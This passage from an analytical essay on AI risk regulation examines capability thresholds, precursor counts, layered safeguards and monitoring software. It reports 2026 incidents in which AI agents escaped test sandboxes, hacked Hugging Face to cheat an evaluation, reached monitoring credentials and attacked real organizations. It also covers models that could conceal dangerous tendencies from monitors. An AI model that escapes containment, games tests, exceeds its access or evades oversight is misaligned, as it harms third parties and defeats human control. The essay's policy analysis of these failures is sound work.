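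They suggested that the weaker requirement might apply only at the beginning of a system's operational life. This resembles a declining schedule, except that the requirement would tighten as evidence about the system accumulated. But each new AI model would start with little evidence of its own. A legislature could require evidence before each reduction in the ceiling, but then it would not know in advance how much risk it had agreed to.

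## What regulators could check in place of an annual probability

An inspector can't measure the annual probability of a catastrophe, but can check a test score, count accidents or confirm whether a safeguard is switched on. A regulator could use any of these in place of the ceiling, provided it knew how that measure related to the risk.

### Capability thresholds derived from a risk threshold

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that a company define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. An inspector would then check what the model can do, which testers can measure much more reliably than risk.

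To convert a ceiling on annual risk into a capability threshold, analysts need a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm. Suppose the ceiling for a catastrophe from AI-assisted biological attacks is one in 10,000 a year. An analyst expects ten groups a year to attempt an attack with a model's help, and thinks one successful attack in 100 would become a catastrophe. The chance of success per attempt must then stay below one in 1,000. The capability threshold is the test score at which a model would raise the chance to that level. A model that scores higher needs safeguards that bring the chance back below it.

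A second analyst might expect 50 groups and think one success in 20 would become a catastrophe. The permitted chance of success would then be one in 25,000. The two analysts could agree on a model's score and still disagree about which score is too high, because nobody can verify the link between capability and risk.

That link also changes over time, because risk depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society is prepared. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly it changed for hacking. In early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organizations in a month. By November, investigators had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. A risk model built on the first case would have been out of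 date within the year.

A declining schedule makes the conversion even harder, because a fixed capability threshold can't enforce a falling ceiling. If the ceiling halves, the permitted chance that an attack succeeds halves too, and the company has to lower its capability threshold or strengthen its safeguards even if its model and the attackers stay the same.

The regulator also has to divide the ceiling among the paths to catastrophe. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. Officials later replaced them with a single limit of one in 10,000, about the sum of the three. They could do this because they knew the main ways a launch can kill people. If an AI regulator gave each known path a share of the ceiling, a path nobody had thought of would have no share and no capability threshold.

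Koessler and colleagues point out two further problems with scope. Developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit on harm within 12 months could miss most of the danger from a model released today. Companies may also measure only the risk they add to what already exists. If ten companies each treated their competitors' models as part of the background, each could report adding almost no risk even if their combined risk were far above the ceiling.

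Later work mostly supports using capability thresholds for now, but does not establish how they relate to risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls them an effective compromise in its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, but warns that capability alone may miss how people use a system after its release. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024. They generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments to enforce them, but reached no consensus on how to justify any specific threshold. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were appropriate in the first place, which may have made them look more popular than they are. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that many cyber thresholds still relied only on capability tests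 or narrow scenarios and had weak ties to evidence.

A regulator that adopted this approach could prove that a company had released a model above the threshold without the required safeguards, but it would no longer have a limit on total risk. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears too lax by its own risk estimates if the model's benefits are substantial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. That may be sensible while the estimates are poor, but it would be incompatible with a binding ceiling.

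### Counting precursors

A precursor is a lesser event that lies on the path to a catastrophe and happens often enough to count. If every catastrophe had to begin with a precursor, then for small risks

annual risk ≈ precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe.

AI companies disclosed several possible precursors in 2026. In July, OpenAI said its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and that there had been warning signs weeks earlier. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents, involving six runs, in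 which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

Suppose regulators count 20 precursor events a year and the annual ceiling is one in 10,000. The chance that an event becomes a catastrophe must then be below one in 200,000. To show this with 95% confidence, regulators would need to see about 600,000 events without a catastrophe. At 20 a year, that would take 30,000 years, the same time they would need if they ignored precursors and watched only for catastrophes.

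This result doesn't depend on the number of events. With 2,000 events a year instead of 20, evidence would arrive 100 times faster, but the permitted chance of catastrophe per event would be 100 times smaller. Five years with 100 harmless events show that the chance per event is below about 3%, which puts the annual risk below 45%. The same limit on annual risk follows from five years without a catastrophe, even if nobody counts the events.

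Dividing the path to catastrophe into stages doesn't by itself shorten the wait for evidence. If an escaped model had to pass three more stages to cause a catastrophe, with a one in 58 chance at each, the chance of catastrophe after an escape would be about one in 200,000. But very few real events would reach the last stage, so regulators would still wait thousands of years to learn about it. Testers could shorten the wait by starting trials in the middle, for example by placing a model in a simulated network as if it had already escaped. About 175 trials of each stage without a failure would then support the one in 58 figure at 95% confidence. These trials would still face the limits of testing, since the simulation would have to resemble the real world closely and the model would have to behave as it would outside a test.

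Incidents are also hard to count. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organizations it reached had not noticed anything. A regulator relying on victims' reports would have counted none of these incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company did not find a fourth incident, from January, until a much larger search turned it up in August.

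The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The smaller set contains runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and most of the transcripts in the larger set presumably gave it far less opportunity. Both figures are correct, but a company that wanted to look safe would choose the second. The yearly number of events is harder to manipulate this way, and the formula uses that number.

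The events also differ in how alarming they are. In Anthropic's first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. In the third, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Counting incidents would give all three the same weight as each other and as OpenAI's case, in which the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude had an open connection that Anthropic and its testing partner didn't know about.

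Some paths to catastrophe may have no precursors. A model that behaved well until it was confident that a harmful action would succeed would produce no precursors to count, so a falling count could mean either that models were becoming safer or that they were getting better at hiding dangerous tendencies.

Precursors are much more useful as evidence that a safeguard has failed than as a basis for estimating an annual probability. If a company's safety case assumes a sealed test environment, the company has to revise that case after a single escape, whatever the annual risk. Regulators can act on the same evidence without first estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is assessing the two companies' replies about their agents' hacks and could open formal investigations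 as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

A legislature could also set a declining limit on precursors, such as 20 escapes in the first year, ten in the second and five in the third. If the limit kept halving, the total permitted over all years would never exceed 40 escapes, and inspectors could check compliance in the early years. By year 6 the limit would be below one escape a year, and a year without escapes would be weak evidence that the company was complying. The schedule would also discourage companies from looking for escapes, unless the law punished failing to search more severely than finding an escape.

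### Dividing the ceiling among safeguards

If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 times. Testers can support each rate at 95% confidence with about 300 trials, whereas testing the pair directly would take 30,000. A regulator could therefore give each safeguard a target failure rate high enough to test, and multiply the rates to reach the ceiling.

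The multiplication is valid only if the second safeguard is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. Suppose one in ten failures of the first safeguard has a cause that also disables the second. Both then fail at least one time in 1,000, which is ten times the ceiling. Even if only one failure in 100 had a shared cause, those failures alone would reach the ceiling.

A second safeguard can add no protection even if the two don't break down together. Suppose 1% of attackers are skilled enough to get past both safeguards every time, and the rest can't get past either. Each safeguard would stop 99 attackers in 100 when tested alone, but adding the second would stop nobody who got past the first.

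Showing that shared causes of failure are rare enough takes as much evidence as testing the two safeguards together. To show that the second safeguard fails in fewer than one in 100 of the cases where the first has failed, testers need about 300 failures of the first. The first fails once in 100 trials, so they need 30,000 trials. Switching the first safeguard off and testing the second alone would be faster, but it would reveal only the second's ordinary weaknesses, because it doesn't reproduce the causes that would disable both in practice.

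Anthropic's incidents show how a single mistake can remove several layers of protection. The company and its testing partner misunderstood each other about internet access, so the network was open when Anthropic thought it was closed. Anthropic also told Claude, wrongly, that it had no internet access. Claude therefore took the real companies it found to be part of the exercise, which weakened another possible safeguard, its reluctance to attack real companies. Anthropic had also deliberately run the tests without the filters it uses on released models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". All four incidents known by September occurred in environments built by the same partner, The Next Web reported.

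Models can share weaknesses too. Across its incidents, Anthropic found, to varying degrees, both a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A developer who used one of these models to monitor another could not assume that the monitor would recognize evidence the first model had disregarded.

Unlike a fire, a capable model might also use its success against one safeguard to defeat the next. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. These included credentials from a tool OpenAI used to monitor its cybersecurity.

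Some pairs of checks amount to a single safeguard because both have to work, as when an automated monitor flags problems and a person decides what to do about each flag. If the monitor catches 99 problems in 100 and the reviewer wrongly dismisses one correct flag in ten, the pair catches only about 89 in 100. Anthropic found that its monitors had flagged some training environments as flawed, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

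Inspectors can't prove that safeguards fail independently, but they can look for obvious signs that they don't, such as two safeguards that share a model, supplier or passwords, or that depend on the same untested assumption. Anthropic has introduced checks that a test environment is sealed, along with a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. An inspector could confirm that these measures are in place. They very probably reduce the risk, but nobody should multiply the layers' failure rates and report the product as an annual probability.

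### Continual estimation

A regulator might instead require software that continuously monitors an AI system, estimates its risk and intervenes when the estimate gets too high. Banerjee and Raju (2026) published a design for this in *CENTRY* in November. Their software tracks the AI system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one is, and uses that measurement to update its estimates of the risk from the AI system's data, hardware and model. Each of the three has a risk budget, and the budgets add up to the total permitted risk. If an estimate rises too far, the software can cut the AI system's computing power, switch to a safer model or require human approval.

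Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm. If an existential catastrophe counts as 1 and everything else as 0, expected harm equals the probability of catastrophe, which is what a ceiling limits.

Their main safety theorem concerns a fixed number of future steps, T. It guarantees with probability 1 − δ that all three risks stay within their budgets throughout. With the allowance divided equally, the condition for every component at every step is

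estimated chance of exceeding the budget + calibration error ≤ δ / (3T).

The calibration error is the most by which the software may underestimate that chance. In the theorem, the 3T small chances of a breach add up to at most δ.

The mathematics is sound, but the condition is very hard to meet. A year of daily steps has 1,095 chances of a breach, so 95% confidence requires the probability of each, including the calibration error, to be below one in 21,900. With hourly steps, the limit is one in 526,000. The software would have to be accurate about probabilities as small as the ceilings that nobody can verify. It would also be harder to check than an ordinary forecaster, because the true risks are hidden and so nobody ever finds out whether a budget was exceeded on a given day.

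Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that calibration is not automatic in real use and that someone has to establish it for each system. They also assume that the available interventions are strong enough to keep the estimates low. Even if both conditions hold, the guarantee leaves a 5% chance that the risk exceeds the budget, with no limit on the excess, so it can't limit the total risk over many years.

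Another of their theorems covers an unlimited future, but it applies to the software's own risk ratings, not to the true risks, so software that rated everything as safe would satisfy it. The software also relies on surprise, which is a weakness for catastrophes because it would have nothing to react to if a model behaved exactly as expected until it caused one.

A regulator could still verify parts of such a system. In one version of the design, a higher risk rating never leads to a weaker intervention, and an inspector can confirm this by reading the rule. The software also learns from a database of past incidents and experiments, which includes a new case only when evidence supports the explanation of what went wrong. Thorough investigations of events like those of 2026 would be useful additions to the database.

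Jackson and colleagues recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which each fact's probability depends on the facts leading to it. Like the structured risk models described earlier, it breaks a risk into parts, and it updates the probabilities of all the parts when new evidence arrives.

In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out a major cyberattack by itself. The analyst puts the annual risk of a disaster at 2% if it can and 0.1% if it can't, which makes the overall risk 0.29% a year. The model then passes a test that 80% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones would pass. This raises the chance that it is capable to 31%, and the annual risk to 0.68%. The network shows how much a test result should change the risk estimate, which a capability threshold does not specify.

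The network guarantees only that the answer follows from the inputs. If the 2% should have been 20%, the risk after the test would be 6.2% a year, and passing or failing the test would not reveal the mistake. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate their method on phishing, which is common enough for analysts to correct many of the inputs from experience. Their paper doesn't offer a definitive threshold even for phishing, and analysts building a network for human extinction would have to rely on judgment for its most important numbers.

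### Holding the ceiling at the verification limit

Once the ceiling reached the verification limit, a legislature could stop lowering it and require companies to keep reducing the risk below it as far as reasonably practicable. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* traces this principle to a British workplace safety law of 1974. Many industries combine it with a fixed upper limit. Risk above that limit is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce, and a company below the limit must still keep adding safety measures until their cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

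Suppose the lowest annual risk regulators could verify were one in 10,000, which is far lower than anyone has demonstrated for AI. A ceiling held there would allow about a 1% risk per century. The annual ceilings would add up without limit, so the schedule would no longer have a finite risk budget.

The actual risk could still have a finite total if companies kept reducing it. If the annual risk began at one in 10,000 and fell by a tenth every year, the total over all time would be only 0.1%. But all of this reduction would be below the verification limit, so nobody could confirm it. If companies ran out of practicable measures when the annual risk reached one in 100,000, the total would again grow without limit, and inspectors couldn't tell that the decline had stopped.

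The cost test would be strict for an event that could kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, a measure that cuts the annual risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives a year in expectation. If a regulator valued each life at $10 million, a company could have to spend up to $80 billion a year on that measure, and more if it could refuse only when the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. However, nobody can show that a particular measure cuts the risk by one in a million rather than one in a billion, which would justify only $80 million a year. Critics already consider the principle vague in ordinary industries, and some say it stifles innovation. For AI, inspectors would probably check whether a company took the precautions experts recommend, much as aviation regulators do for software.

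The ceiling could also start to fall again as the evidence improved. The total would then be finite only if the evidence grew quickly enough. The next table assumes that the ceiling starts at one in 10,000 and always equals the verification limit, which halves when the amount of evidence doubles.

| Growth of the evidence | Ceiling in year 10 | Sum of ceilings over 100 years | Sum over all time |
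|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | unlimited |
| Same amount added every year | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | unlimited |
| 10% a year | 1 in 24,000 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 50% a year | 1 in 384,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Annual ceilings with an infinite sum can be safer in practice than ceilings with a finite sum. Adding the same amount of evidence every year gives an infinite sum, but it would take about 34,000 years to exceed the finite sum from 10% annual growth in evidence. For shorter planning periods, how fast the ceiling falls in the first few decades matters more than whether the sum converges.

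Every row except the first assumes that evidence keeps accumulating. A new model can make much of the old evidence irrelevant, and more tests can't remove the chance that the analysis is wrong. If either problem kept the verification limit at one in 10,000, the first row would apply.

A legislature that wanted to cap the total risk could put a time limit on the fixed ceiling. If it accepted a total of two in 1,000, a ceiling of one in 10,000 a year could stay in place for 20 years. After that, companies would have to stop unless they could demonstrate a lower risk or the legislature voted to accept more.
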